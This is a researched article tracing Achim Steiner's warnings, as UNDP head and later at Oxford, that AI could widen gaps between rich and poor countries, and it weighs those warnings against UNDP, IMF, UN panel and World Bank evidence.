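# Achim Steiner's warnings about an AI divide between rich and poor countries

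## What did Steiner first warn of, and from what position did he speak?

Achim Steiner is a Brazilian-German development official who headed the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development agency, from April 2017 to June 2025. From 2018 on, he argued in public that digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), could widen the gaps between rich and poor countries unless governments and companies chose to prevent it. He made parts of this argument in a press release quotation, a foreword and a conference speech. UNDP reports from the same years contain a fuller version, and their words are easily mistaken for his.

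### The office and the terms

Steiner came to technology from environmental policy. He ran the conservation body IUCN, then led the UN Environment Programme from 2006 to 2016, and then the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford. He left for UNDP within a year and returned to the school as a senior fellow in January 2026, according to Oxford Martin School's *Priorities for the new UN Secretary-General*.

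UNDP advises governments and runs projects with them in some 170 countries and territories. The UN Secretary-General picks its head, the Administrator, and the General Assembly confirms the choice. The Administrator has a large say in what the staff work on and what the agency talks about. Under Steiner, UNDP launched a digital strategy in early 2019 and opened a network of "Accelerator Labs" to find and test local ideas. The network covered 78 countries a year later. But an Executive Board of member states must approve the agency's plans and budget, and most of its money comes from voluntary contributions. UNDP also cannot tax technology companies, regulate AI models or oblige governments to lay cable, so when Steiner warned about technology, he was mostly asking others to act.

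Steiner talked from early on about the digital divide, the gap between people or countries that have usable internet, devices and digital skills and those that do not. The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to build, run, adapt and benefit from AI. A country can close much of its digital divide and still lag behind in AI, because AI also requires compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. *The Next Great Divergence*, a later UNDP report on Asia and the Pacific, also lists skills and systems of governance among the things many countries lack.

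UNDP sorts countries into four groups, from low to very high human development, using the Human Development Index (HDI), a score that combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In economic history, the "great divergence" is the widening of income gaps between countries during the Industrial Revolution, when a few societies industrialised and many others went on selling primary commodities. UNDP adopted the term as a comparison for what digital technology, and later AI in particular, might do.

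### 2018: automation and 400 million jobs

On 25 September 2018, during the UN General Assembly, Steiner moderated a UNDP event in New York called "Curse or Cure? Leaving No One Behind in an Age of Technological Revolution". According to UNDP's press release on the event, *Digital revolution can unlock prosperity with right policy mix* (2018), he began with the benefits of technology, citing AI that supports medical diagnosis, satellite images that help fight deforestation, and drones that map areas at risk of disaster. He then warned of "a real risk" that technological change would deepen inequality "within and between countries", and said that AI and automation could threaten 400 million jobs, or 15% of the world's workforce.

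*Curse or Cure?*, the concept note UNDP staff wrote for the event, also uses the phrase about inequality within and between countries, and explains it. Within rich countries, automation and offshoring had already put middle-skilled workers out of work and increased income inequality. Poorer countries, meanwhile, might not be able to follow the East Asian economies from farming to low-wage factory work and on to richer industries. Their opportunities to industrialise seemed to be running out earlier, and at lower incomes, than their predecessors' had, and those with a foothold in global supply chains might lose it if companies brought production home. *Curse or Cure?* lists AI as one of several digital technologies, along with faster internet, remote sensors, satellite imagery and greater computing power. But it ties the warning about inequality to AI and automation in particular, and reports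 some concern that the disruption would grow as the two took hold.

IISD (2018), a think tank that reports on UN meetings, published its own account of the discussion. Molly Kinder of the US think tank New America spoke most directly about the divide between countries. She argued that machines were taking over the low-skilled work with which poor countries start to industrialise, leaving them less time to live off it. Sakiko Fukuda-Parr of The New School objected to corporate control of innovation. According to IISD, Steiner spoke more generally of a need to change how the public owns the products of national development and how governments deal with the market.

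Steiner credited the figure of 400 million to "some of the latest research" without naming the source, and the press release has no reference. The figure almost certainly came from *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), published nine months earlier by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. This identification is based on matching figures, since 400 million and 15% appear together in the report.

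The institute's researchers studied how much of today's work machines might displace by 2030. They covered 46 countries with almost 90% of the world's economic output and broke occupations down into activities. They estimated that it was already technically possible to automate about half of all paid activities. How much would be automated depended on costs, wages, regulation and social acceptance, so they modelled slow and fast adoption. In the slowest case, about 10 million full-time workers would be displaced, close to 0% of the workforce, and in the fastest, about 800 million, or 30%. The 400 million figure is the midpoint of that range. The researchers wrote that their intent was "not to forecast".

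The institute also estimated that rising incomes, ageing populations, and investment in buildings and energy could create demand for between 555 million and 890 million workers over the same period, more than offsetting the midpoint loss. Even so, 75 million people would have to change occupation in the midpoint case and 375 million in the fastest. Steiner gave the midpoint but left out the range, the date and the new jobs. His "could" was a fair hedge, but a listener would have come away with a firmer number than the institute had offered.

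The figure is indirect evidence at best of a widening gap between countries. In the midpoint scenario automation displaced 9% of work in India and 26% in Japan, because employers have more reason to automate where wages are high. Rich countries would therefore lose a larger share of their jobs. They might well also collect the larger share of the productivity gains, which could widen the gap, but a count of displaced workers doesn't measure those gains. UNDP also used a much more alarming estimate for poor countries. The concept note put the share of jobs at risk in developing countries as high as two-thirds, without a source, and UNDP repeated the number in *Harnessing the Digital Revolution*, an undated web page from about the same time. Compared with 9% for India, two-thirds looks like an estimate of what machines could technically do, regardless of whether anybody would pay for them to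 do it.

### 2019: half the world offline

On 25 September 2019, exactly a year later, Steiner spoke about internet access at another General Assembly event. He said that 49% of the world still had no internet access, and that those left out were mostly in developing countries, mostly women, and often in countries emerging from conflict (UNDP, 2019). The Nigerian newspaper THISDAY published the statement on 3 October as *Digital Technologies Revolutionising Global Devt, Says UNDP Chief* (2019). His figure matches ITU's *Frontier Technologies to Protect the Environment and Tackle Climate Change*, in which the UN's telecommunications agency put the number of people online at 3.9 billion, just over half the world's population.

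In the same speech, Steiner put AI first in a list with drones, mobile money and blockchain, technologies he said were already easing poverty, hunger and disease. UNDP was running a public consultation at the time, and the 360 or so people who had answered similarly named the digital divide among the top problems and AI for agriculture among the top solutions. On this view, the danger for a poor country was that it would not get the technology. Steiner held to it through the first year of the pandemic. In *Beyond Recovery, Towards 2030*, Steiner (2020) pointed to unequal digital access and literacy "between and within countries", and gave the example of the 80% of students in Africa for whom online lessons were almost impossible because they lacked reliable internet and electricity.

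### The "new great divergence"

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution came from the Human Development Report. UNDP has published the report since 1990, and an editorially independent office writes it. The findings of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2019* (2019) are not the official position of UNDP or of the member states on its board, according to the disclaimer at the front. Pedro Conceição, the office's director, was the lead author. Steiner supplied the foreword and, according to Conceição's acknowledgements, asked for a report for the public as well as for policymakers and experts.

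Conceição's team based the argument on a distinction between basic and enhanced capabilities. A capability, in the sense of the economist Amartya Sen, is a freedom to do or be something one has reason to want. Surviving early childhood, finishing primary school and having a mobile phone count as basic; higher education and a fast internet connection count as enhanced. Poor countries were catching up in basic capabilities but falling further behind in enhanced ones. Between 2007 and 2017, mobile subscriptions per 100 people rose from 39 to 99 in developing countries and from 102 to 127 in developed countries, which had little room left to grow. By 2017, countries with very high human development had 28.3 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, while those with low human development had 0.8.

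UNDP and Steiner both highlighted this last comparison, saying that broadband was growing 15 times faster at the top than at the bottom. The top group added 12.3 subscriptions per 100 people over the decade and the bottom group added 0.8, which gives the ratio of 15. In percentage terms the poorest group grew faster, since it started from almost nothing. The absolute gap did widen, from about 16 subscriptions per 100 people to more than 27, so the team's conclusion holds for fixed lines. But counting only fixed lines understates internet access in poor countries, where many people go online by phone. Developing countries had 53.6 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people in 2017, roughly half the rate in developed ones.

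The team then asked whether technology would cause a "New Great Divergence". The Industrial Revolution had separated the societies that industrialised from the rest, and machine learning might leave behind "entire groups of people, even countries". Unlike in the nineteenth century, the team wrote, people almost everywhere already knew of the new technologies and could in principle get access to them, but their capacity to use them varied. The team came closest to the later idea of an AI divide when it argued that developing countries could not build their own AI without bandwidth comparable to that of rich countries.

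The team acknowledged that its evidence did not fit a simple split between rich and poor countries. Bandwidth per person in high-income countries was 22 times that of the rest of the world in 2007, but only about 3 times in 2017. Much of the catching up took place in East Asia and the Pacific, which by then held 52% of the world's installed bandwidth, and China had held more than any other country since 2011. The team cited an estimate that North America and East Asia would take about 70% of the economic benefits of AI by 2030. By that estimate, countries would still diverge, but China would be among those gaining most and much of the rich world would not.

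Much of the technology chapter was about inequality inside countries. Labour's share of national income had been falling since the 1980s, firms that rely heavily on information technology had raised their prices furthest above cost, and large platforms were gaining power over the people who work through them. The team was calmer about jobs than UNDP had been the year before. They cautioned that assuming machines replace whole occupations leads to high estimates of the number of jobs at risk. Software may find the anomaly in a radiologist's scan, but someone still has to plan the treatment and talk to the family. The McKinsey researchers had already analysed work by activity rather than by occupation, so this caution may apply more to the two-thirds figure than to Steiner's 400 million. The team thought that whether AI would displace labour overall or create new demand for it depended on policy.

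Little of this appears in Steiner's own foreword, which was about street protest and power. He described a new gap in higher education and broadband access, "opportunities once considered luxuries", but mentioned neither AI nor a great divergence. UNDP did not devote a Human Development Report to AI until 2025. The press office gave the comparison more emphasis. UNDP's *To answer global protests, tackle new inequalities* (2019), the release for the launch in Bogotá on 9 December, describes a possible "new great divergence" in society at large and adds climate change to technology as a cause. Steiner's quotations in the same release are about the unequal distribution of wealth and power.

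He kept to that theme with reporters. Wulfhorst (2019), of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, quoted him as saying the new inequalities could become "extremely dangerous and highly volatile", by which he meant burning cars, millions of protesters and toppled governments, in rich and emerging countries as well as in developing ones with a new middle class. Wulfhorst's sentence about AI comes from the report's text. Lieberman (2019), in *A 'new generation of inequalities' requires sharper measurement, UNDP chief says*, recorded him giving the broadband figure at a briefing and complaining that national averages hide how wealth is spread within a country. He gave about equal weight to the gaps between countries and within them, and if anything was more animated about the second.

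By February 2020 Steiner was using a slightly rearranged version of the phrase. In the prepared text of a speech to a student-run development forum in Oxford, which UNDP published as *From Council to Community* (2020), he said the 2019 report had shown a "Great New Divergence in society", fuelled by climate change and technology, that could bring further division and instability. The rest of the text is about protest movements and governments' failure to keep up with them. Its examples of technology are social media that distorts elections and text messages that let citizens in Papua New Guinea report corruption.

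Steiner evidently spoke more loosely than his prepared text, which does not mention AI. *These 4 trends will define the future of development, Achim Steiner says* (Worley, 2020) reports that he named inequality, decarbonisation, governance and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the spread of digital technology, AI and related inventions. He told the audience that these inventions would "change everything" and that governing them mattered as much as the technology did. His example was digital finance, which might let savers see what banks do with their money.

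## How did his argument change between 2022 and 2026?

### 2022: designing for latecomers

In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steiner gave an interview about digital inclusion at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. Lacina published the transcript as *Achim Steiner of UNDP on empathy, tech policy*. Steiner defined digital inclusion as a deliberate effort to cater for people unlikely to be early users of a technology, such as young people who cannot afford access and women whose communities have traditionally kept them from it. Without that effort, he said, inequality grows by default, because the future is digital and "if you're not part of it, you're out of it". He cited the 2019 Human Development Report, but in milder terms than the "great divergence", saying that digitalisation could be among the greatest drivers of inequality or of equality.

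In 2019 he had counted the people without internet access. Now he said that fibre-optic cable and subscribers were not enough, and that a country had to build a "digital ecosystem". By this he meant data privacy law, schools that teach digital skills, credit for young entrepreneurs, and rules that keep markets open. He pointed to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, and attributed much of its success to the central bank's decision to let a phone company run a financial platform.

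Steiner wanted companies to develop services with excluded groups in mind, and regulators to stop early starters from becoming monopolies, as he thought some large platforms had. He discussed AI only briefly, saying that governments and companies needed to agree quickly on which uses of it were justifiable. Algorithms were known to be biased, he said, and an insurer's software could turn away a whole group of people. This concern was about inequality within a country. He came closest to describing a divide in who controls the technology when he said that shared learning would keep Silicon Valley from defining who belongs to the new world. When Lacina asked what could hold progress back, Steiner talked about the war in Ukraine, food and fuel prices, and the 80 developing countries close to debt distress.

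### 2023 and 2024: AI by name

Steiner's speeches did not change immediately after ChatGPT was released. In September 2023, he and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of ITU, opened a UN event together (Bogdan-Martin and Steiner 2023, *SDG Digital*). Steiner called digital technology possibly the single greatest variable in development. He also said that the future was "not predestined: we have choices", an argument he later applied to AI. His examples were biodiversity maps, the tracking of vaccine supplies, and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity and payments that governments can use to run their services. Only Bogdan-Martin mentioned AI. She also raised the shortage of skills, saying that more than 200 million jobs in sub-Saharan Africa would require digital skills by 2030.

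In October 2024, in *The Hamburg Sustainability Conference Opening Remarks*, Steiner (2024) said that AI was changing lives and helping governments deal with the loss of nature, but that its benefits "are not spread evenly". He proposed helping countries invest in digital public infrastructure and close the digital divide, much as he had for digital technology in general a year earlier. The next day, quoted in UNDP's *Global collective action platform for Responsible AI for Sustainable Development* (2024), he said that responsible use of AI would be transformative in "closing gaps". The remarks are compatible, since the first describes the present and the second describes what might be possible, but they show how much his emphasis depended on the occasion.

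### January 2025: a tenth of the gains

On 23 January 2025 Steiner spoke with Godfrey Mutizwa of CNBC Africa in Davos. According to the introduction on the interview's web page, CNBC Africa's *Steiner* (2025), he said that uncertainty caused by geopolitical divisions was disrupting development programmes around the world and hurting African countries most. The headline is about UNDP's work with African governments on adopting AI. The rest of the page is an automatically generated summary, with a warning that it may not be accurate. In it, he raises the inequalities that AI could cause and calls for investment in skills and institutions so that developing countries benefit too. This sounds like him, but the summary is weak evidence of what he said because it was generated automatically.

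A week later, he made the case with numbers in a speech to UNDP's Executive Board. The prepared text, UNDP's *First Regular Session of the Executive Board 2025* (2025), has a section headed "The Digital Revolution – Empowerment or Exclusion?". Steiner said that AI was projected to add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that only about 10% of the economic impact would benefit the Global South (a loose term for developing countries), excluding China. Well over half of the world's people would thus share about $1.6 trillion. Their countries already produce more than a tenth of world output, so they would fall further behind if the projection held.

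This is his most explicit statement that AI could divide countries, rather than people within them. He gave no source for either number in the text. Because he left out China, the division he described is not simply between rich and poor countries, and neither was the one in the 2019 report.

### The 2025 Human Development Report

UNDP released its next major statement on AI, the Human Development Report, on 6 May 2025, six weeks before Steiner left. Pedro Conceição was again the lead author. In the overview, *A matter of choice* (2025), his team called it self-defeating to predict what AI will do and asked instead which choices would make AI work for people.

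As in 2019, the team analysed tasks rather than whole jobs, but AI could now do some non-routine tasks that older software could not. An employer can therefore use AI to replace workers or to make them better at their jobs. The team wanted governments to favour the second use through taxes, worker protection and new benchmarks that measure what an AI model contributes to human development. They warned against what the economist Daron Acemoğlu calls "so-so AI", which destroys jobs without raising productivity. As evidence that AI can help workers instead of replacing them, they cited radiologists, who were in as much demand as ever a decade after people predicted they would disappear, and call centres, where AI helped new staff more than experienced ones.

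It is less clear who gets to choose. The team acknowledged that AI depends on computing power, data and talent, that some of these are highly concentrated, and that few people have much direct say. The United States received $70.2 billion of AI investment in 2024, more than any other country, and hosts about half of the world's data centres, according to figures from the report given in UN News' *‘Alarming’ slowdown in human development*. The phrase "a matter of choice" is more accurate for a government that can pay for data centres than for one whose citizens lack reliable electricity. The team answered that access is only part of the problem, and that a second divide would open between societies that use AI to complement their workers and societies that use it to compete with them.

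According to the report, the gap in the Human Development Index (HDI) between countries with low and very high human development had widened for four years in a row, after shrinking for decades. The projected rise in the global index for 2024 was the smallest since records began 35 years earlier, excluding the crisis years of 2020 and 2021. On the trend before 2020, the world as a whole would have reached an HDI of 0.800, the threshold for very high human development, by 2030, but the team now expected a delay of decades.

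They attributed all of this to lasting damage from 2020 and 2021 and to three pressures on poor countries: too little outside finance, fewer openings in manufacturing, and trade tensions that limit exports. They listed automation as one reason for the lack of factory jobs, but they did not blame AI, which they mentioned only afterwards as a "wildcard". The timing supports them, because the gap began to widen before ChatGPT existed. But in Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam must embrace inclusive AI to sustain human development, says UNDP*, a UNDP interviewee called AI a powerful new factor in the slowdown, because well-equipped countries were starting to gain from it while others struggled to keep up.

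### What people expected

For the same report, UNDP surveyed more than 21,000 people between November 2024 and January 2025 in 21 countries that hold 63% of the world's population. Interviewers asked 19 questions in 36 languages, phoning people at random in all but two countries, where they polled online. On average across education, health and work, about 20% of respondents had used AI in the past month. About two-thirds of respondents in countries with low, medium and high HDI expected to use it for those purposes within a year, compared with 46% in countries with very high HDI.

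Among respondents, 61% expected AI to augment their work, 51% expected it to automate some of that work, and nearly four in ten expected both. Only 13% feared that it would lead to job losses, Davies reported in the Euronews article *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all*. In countries with low and medium human development, 70% thought AI would make them more productive.

These are hopes, and the team treated them as such, writing that the task was to avoid "development disappointment". The jump from 20% to two-thirds compares what people did last month with what they thought they were likely to do next year. A telephone poll leaves out people without a phone, who are also the least likely to use AI. The overview pools low-HDI countries with medium-HDI ones when it compares country groups, so a reader can't tell whether the optimism extends to the countries that are falling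 behind.

### Steiner's own part in the report

In his foreword, Steiner wrote that AI "risks deepening the divides of a world already off balance". He argued that AI would entrench existing injustices if societies failed to deal with them, but could magnify the best of what humanity can do if they invested in people and equity. He called both utopian and dystopian predictions misleading because they hide the decisions people are making now. He also warned that expecting AI alone to solve development problems was complacent, because the obstacles were mostly political and social.

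Steiner warned of a threat to 400 million jobs in his 2018 speech, but in the foreword he wrote that the fear of replacement arises only when we reduce people to "mere task-performers".

He was even more hopeful at the launch. He called the slowdown a very real threat to global progress that could leave the world "less secure, more divided", then presented AI as one way to reverse it. IISD reported him as saying that the right choices could "reignite human development". But AI does not directly reduce debt, increase aid or remove trade barriers. The case for AI as a remedy depends on productivity gains, and the overview's evidence for those comes largely from call centres, writing, software development and management consulting, which employ few people in the poorest countries.

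### After UNDP: from development to security

Steiner gave his last speech to the Executive Board on 4 June 2025 and left office on 15 June, after two terms. In the speech, UNDP's *Annual Session of the Executive Board 2025* (2025), he counted AI among the agency's achievements, citing the more than 90 AI applications it was using and its AI training for staff. He was more worried about money, since aid from rich countries was on course to fall by 9 to 17% in a year. He also asked for a new idea of national security based on human security, meaning the safety of people rather than of states. This interest dated back to at least November 2023, when OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, shows him speaking on human versus national security.

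He took up the argument again when he returned to the Oxford Martin School. In *Rethinking security in an interconnected age*, an Oxford Martin School interview dated 16 January 2026, he said that for most societies the greatest dangers come from systemic forces such as climate change, disease and a technological revolution, and that no country can manage them alone. He named digital and emerging technologies as one of three areas for closer study, along with climate and health. He said that digital systems could spread fear and misinformation at scale, that cyberattacks could disable infrastructure, and that AI raised questions about "governance, accountability and control".

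Steiner directs the resulting programme. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Security Futures*, it will set up a Security Futures Lab with partners on five continents over three years. The lab's remit includes algorithmic security, and the programme's page describes AI as making it harder to tell what is real and easier to manipulate fear. In the interview, Steiner did not mention the unequal spread of AI's benefits, his theme in 2024 and 2025. He still argued from the situation of poor countries, but his example was rainfall in the Sahel.

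Since October 2025 he has also chaired the Hamburg Sustainability Conference, which UNDP helped to found. IISD's *Summary report, 29–30 June 2026* (2026) records him speaking at that year's meeting about renewable energy, young people and hope, but records no remarks by him on AI. Others there did discuss AI, including Ivana Živković of UNDP, who said that responsible AI must enable countries to shape their own digital futures.

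Steiner is not known to have said anything about humans losing control of AI, or about AI causing a global catastrophe. He came closest in the January 2026 interview, where he used the word "control" without explaining it. He also spoke there of reducing "the likelihood of catastrophe", but in a sentence about security in general, and he declined to rank risks because what feels existential in one place may not in another. The 2025 report gives little reason to think he was holding back a stronger view. According to Davies, its argument was that machines cannot take over because algorithms can't frame problems for themselves. That is a poor answer to most people who worry about losing control, because they also worry about systems pursuing goals humans gave them in ways nobody intended.

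### What he named himself

The table lists the main dated statements and marks which of four ingredients of AI capacity Steiner named in his own words. The question marks are for the CNBC Africa interview, because its written account is machine-generated. Connectivity, which here includes the digital divide, comes up most often. When he mentioned data, he meant privacy, safe use or evidence for policymakers, not the data companies need to train models. Steiner did not mention computing power in any statement with a reliable text, although Conceição's team put it first among the inputs to AI.

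| Date | Statement | Compute | Data | Connectivity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | UNDP event on automation and jobs | no | no | no | no |
| September 2019 | Speech on internet access | no | no | yes | no |
| May 2022 | Interview with Lacina | no | yes | yes | yes |
| September 2023 | Joint remarks by Bogdan-Martin and Steiner | no | yes | yes | no |
| October 2024 | Opening remarks in Hamburg by Steiner | no | no | yes | no |
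| 23 January 2025 | Davos interview with CNBC Africa | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 30 January 2025 | Executive Board speech, text from UNDP | no | yes | yes | yes |
| May 2025 | Foreword to the Human Development Report, UNDP | no | no | no | no |
| January 2026 | Interview with the Oxford Martin School | no | no | no | no |

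## Does the evidence show AI widening the gap between countries?

The evidence mostly shows why the gap could widen. UN bodies and economists have measured how unevenly the resources AI depends on are spread across countries, and their models project smaller gains for poor countries as a result. They have not yet shown that AI is causing national incomes to diverge.

### What counts as a wider gap

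In an invented example, people in one country earn $50,000 a year on average and people in another earn $1,000. After AI arrives, incomes grow by 5% in the rich country and 10% in the poor one, to $52,500 and $1,100. The ratio falls from 50 to about 48, so the poor country is catching up, but the difference in dollars grows from $49,000 to $51,400. If both rates held every year, that difference would keep growing for about 70 years, and average incomes would be equal after about 84.

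AI could widen the gap in dollars even while helping poor countries proportionally more. Almost any useful technology would do the same, so a wider dollar gap is weak evidence against AI. In Steiner's January 2025 figures, developing countries outside China received only a tenth of the gains, which implied that the gap would widen in relative terms too.

### Four inputs, and who has them

Computing power is the most basic requirement for AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and every answer the model gives takes more chip time. A country without chips has to rent them abroad, so its firms pay a price somebody else sets, its researchers can afford fewer experiments and may leave, and the supplier can cut off access. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries together had 10%,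 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

By this measure Germany and Ghana both sit in the last 10%, so compute doesn't cleanly separate rich countries from poor ones. The figures also show where the machines are, not who can rent them. Using a model takes far less energy than training one, as the telecoms executive Hatem Dowidar pointed out on a Davos panel in January 2025 (transcript in Digital Watch's *AI* (2025)). A country can therefore use AI it could never have built, though doing so still costs money. Indonesia needs roughly $3 billion of computing infrastructure by 2030, according to UNDP's *The Hidden Footprint and Opportunity of AI’s Economic Promise* (2026), which gives no source for the figure.

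A shortage of data has a less visible effect. Language models learn from text, so they are weakest on languages and places with little of it. A farmer who speaks such a language gets worse answers or has to find someone who reads English, and the gains go to people who already had an education. The United Nations panel found that developers build and test for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, although more than 1,000 have the digital foundations for inclusion. Models also give unsafe answers more often in the neglected languages. The panel did not break the language gap down by country, but it did report that a locally adapted assistant in one national health app reached 93% accuracy in first-line triage, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. In Kenya, similar clinical support in English improved outcomes, so language probably matters less where professionals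 already work in English.

Poor countries have made more progress on connectivity than on any other input to AI. Most people use AI through a distant data centre, so they need a device, electricity, a signal and money for data. Steiner said in 2019 that 49% of the world's people were offline. The United Nations panel put the share at 25%, so it has roughly halved. But a signal isn't enough. According to Digital Watch, Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, told the Davos panel that networks covered about 93% of Rwandans and that 81% of households had electricity. She blamed the remaining gap in use on poor digital skills and the price of devices and data.

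Electricity matters even more to a country that wants its own data centres. UNDP cites a projection that data centres' electricity use may nearly triple by 2030. It also warns that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids could host data centres for foreign companies and get the pollution but little of the income.

Using AI well also takes skill. Workers have to know what to ask and when to distrust the answer, and employers have to reorganise work around the tool, which takes longer. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them clearly more productive, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. In Asia and the Pacific, roughly a quarter of people in towns and under a fifth of those in the countryside can do a basic spreadsheet calculation, according to ITU data that UNDP retrieved in September 2025.

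Spreadsheet skills are a dated measure of whether people can use AI, a tool they can operate by talking. AI may even make up for some missing skills. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), cites studies in which AI made junior software developers 21 to 67% more productive and senior ones 7 to 26%. But those junior developers could already program, so the studies provide little evidence about people who have never used a computer at work.

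### UNDP's case for a "Next Great Divergence"

UNDP published *The Next Great Divergence* on 2 December 2025, five and a half months after Steiner left, so its conclusions are not his. Like the 2019 Human Development Report, it makes a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. The principal author was Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025). UNDP's bureau for Asia and the Pacific produced the report, which is mainly about that region.

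Muthukrishna's team listed the likely benefits and harms of AI for people, the economy and government. They argued that richer countries would get more of the benefits (the capability gap) and poorer countries would suffer more of the harms (the vulnerability gap). For example, a rich government can pay to retrain a clerk who loses her job to software, while a poor one may not have the money. The team's evidence came from nine background papers, country examples and existing statistics, including ITU's internet data and the 2023 AI Preparedness Index from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

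The most useful figures measure existing AI use and patents. AI had reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70% of them lived in developing countries, according to UNDP. In some high-income countries two in three people used AI tools, while in many low-income countries about 5% did. *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (UNDP, 2025), the press release for the report's launch, attributes nearly 70% of the world's AI patents to China. The report described China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well placed to benefit, and Afghanistan, the Maldives and Myanmar as badly placed, according to the Associated Press article *UN warns about AI becoming another ‘Great Divergence’* (Kurtenbach, 2025).

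The evidence that the gap will widen is thinner. The IMF index scores digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, all of which tend to improve as countries get richer, so a low score largely confirms that a country is poor and can't show that AI will make it relatively poorer. In his launch presentation, Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for the region, explains why countries might diverge but doesn't estimate by how much. UNDP also told the press that youth employment was "already declining" in jobs with high exposure to AI, but the data were American. Schellekens advises caution for that reason in his slide on the subject.

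### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

The experts described a chain from the technology to access, then adoption by firms and public services, then wider diffusion, and finally economic results. A country can get stuck at any link. Cheap access to a chatbot doesn't help a clinic that has nowhere to refer the patients it diagnoses. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the screening saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them.

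The United Nations panel also argued that the AI divide is about influence as well as access. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. The panel said only that AI "may" widen income gaps between countries. Most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warned that their results may not hold where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

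In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. In Denmark, researchers found effects close to zero. If results differ this much between two rich countries, American data are a poor guide to AI's effects in a poor country such as Myanmar.

### What the growth models predict

The most detailed forecast comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper. They started with an assumed productivity gain for a benchmark country and scaled it for everyone else. Relative to the United States, the rule comes to this:

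*gain = US gain × (preparedness ÷ US preparedness) × (exposure ÷ US exposure) × access*

Preparedness is the country's score on the IMF index. Exposure depends on the share of the country's workers in jobs that AI can affect, which is lower in farming and manual work. Access is 1 for a country that can get the technology freely and 0.5 for one that faces restrictions on chips and data. The United States scores 0.77 for preparedness and low-income countries average 0.35, so even a low-income country with the same mix of jobs would get about 45% of the American productivity gain. The economists ran these gains through a model of the world economy with trade, investment and monetary policy. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with unrestricted access.

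| Country group | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies, mainly Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The US gain is twice that of low-income countries, but if American incomes had been 50 times those of a low-income country, the high case would raise the ratio only to about 51. With restricted access, the US gain is more than three times that of low-income countries, and better preparedness narrows the gap without closing it. These differences in income gains follow fairly directly from the scaling rule, because the economists assumed that unprepared countries gain less productivity. They called their results scenarios rather than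 definitive forecasts.

Gambacorta and colleagues report a similar exercise covering 70 countries. If AI raised US productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade, average GDP in advanced economies would gain more than 2 percentage points on emerging ones. If emerging economies closed half of their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would fall to less than 1 point. This suggests policy could limit the divergence, but the policies cost money, and according to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026), nearly half of the world's poorest countries are in debt distress or at high risk of it. Both exercises also use the IMF's preparedness index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

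Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, add a mechanism that doesn't depend on the scaling rule alone. Prepared economies adopt AI early and grow at once. Poorer ones adopt it late and face a higher cost of capital in the meantime, so they could lose growth before they gain any. The economists expect this divergence to be temporary, but possibly long-lasting.

Estimates differ far more on how much AI will add than on which countries will gain more. Steiner's figure of $15.7 trillion by 2030 is well over a tenth of world output, whereas the IMF economists' high case adds nearly 4% in ten years. UNDP suggested that AI, once in wide use, could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. Over a decade that would compound to about 22%, roughly seven times the IMF economists' high case for emerging Asia. The IMF economists based their assumptions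 on studies of AI tools from around 2023, and AI models have improved enormously since. Under their method, a larger productivity gain in the United States means a larger gap between countries, unless poorer countries catch up in preparedness.

Beyond these forecasts, only a few effects on poorer economies have been observed, and they are mixed. Gambacorta and colleagues cite early evidence of harm to call centres and outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, but they also note that demand for AI has increased exports of semiconductors and computing equipment from several emerging economies.

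### The case for catching up

The World Bank draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. World Bank researchers found that the share of jobs generative AI might automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in low- and middle-income ones. This finding complicates UNDP's argument about a vulnerability gap, though UNDP can answer that most poor countries lack the unemployment insurance that rich countries have.

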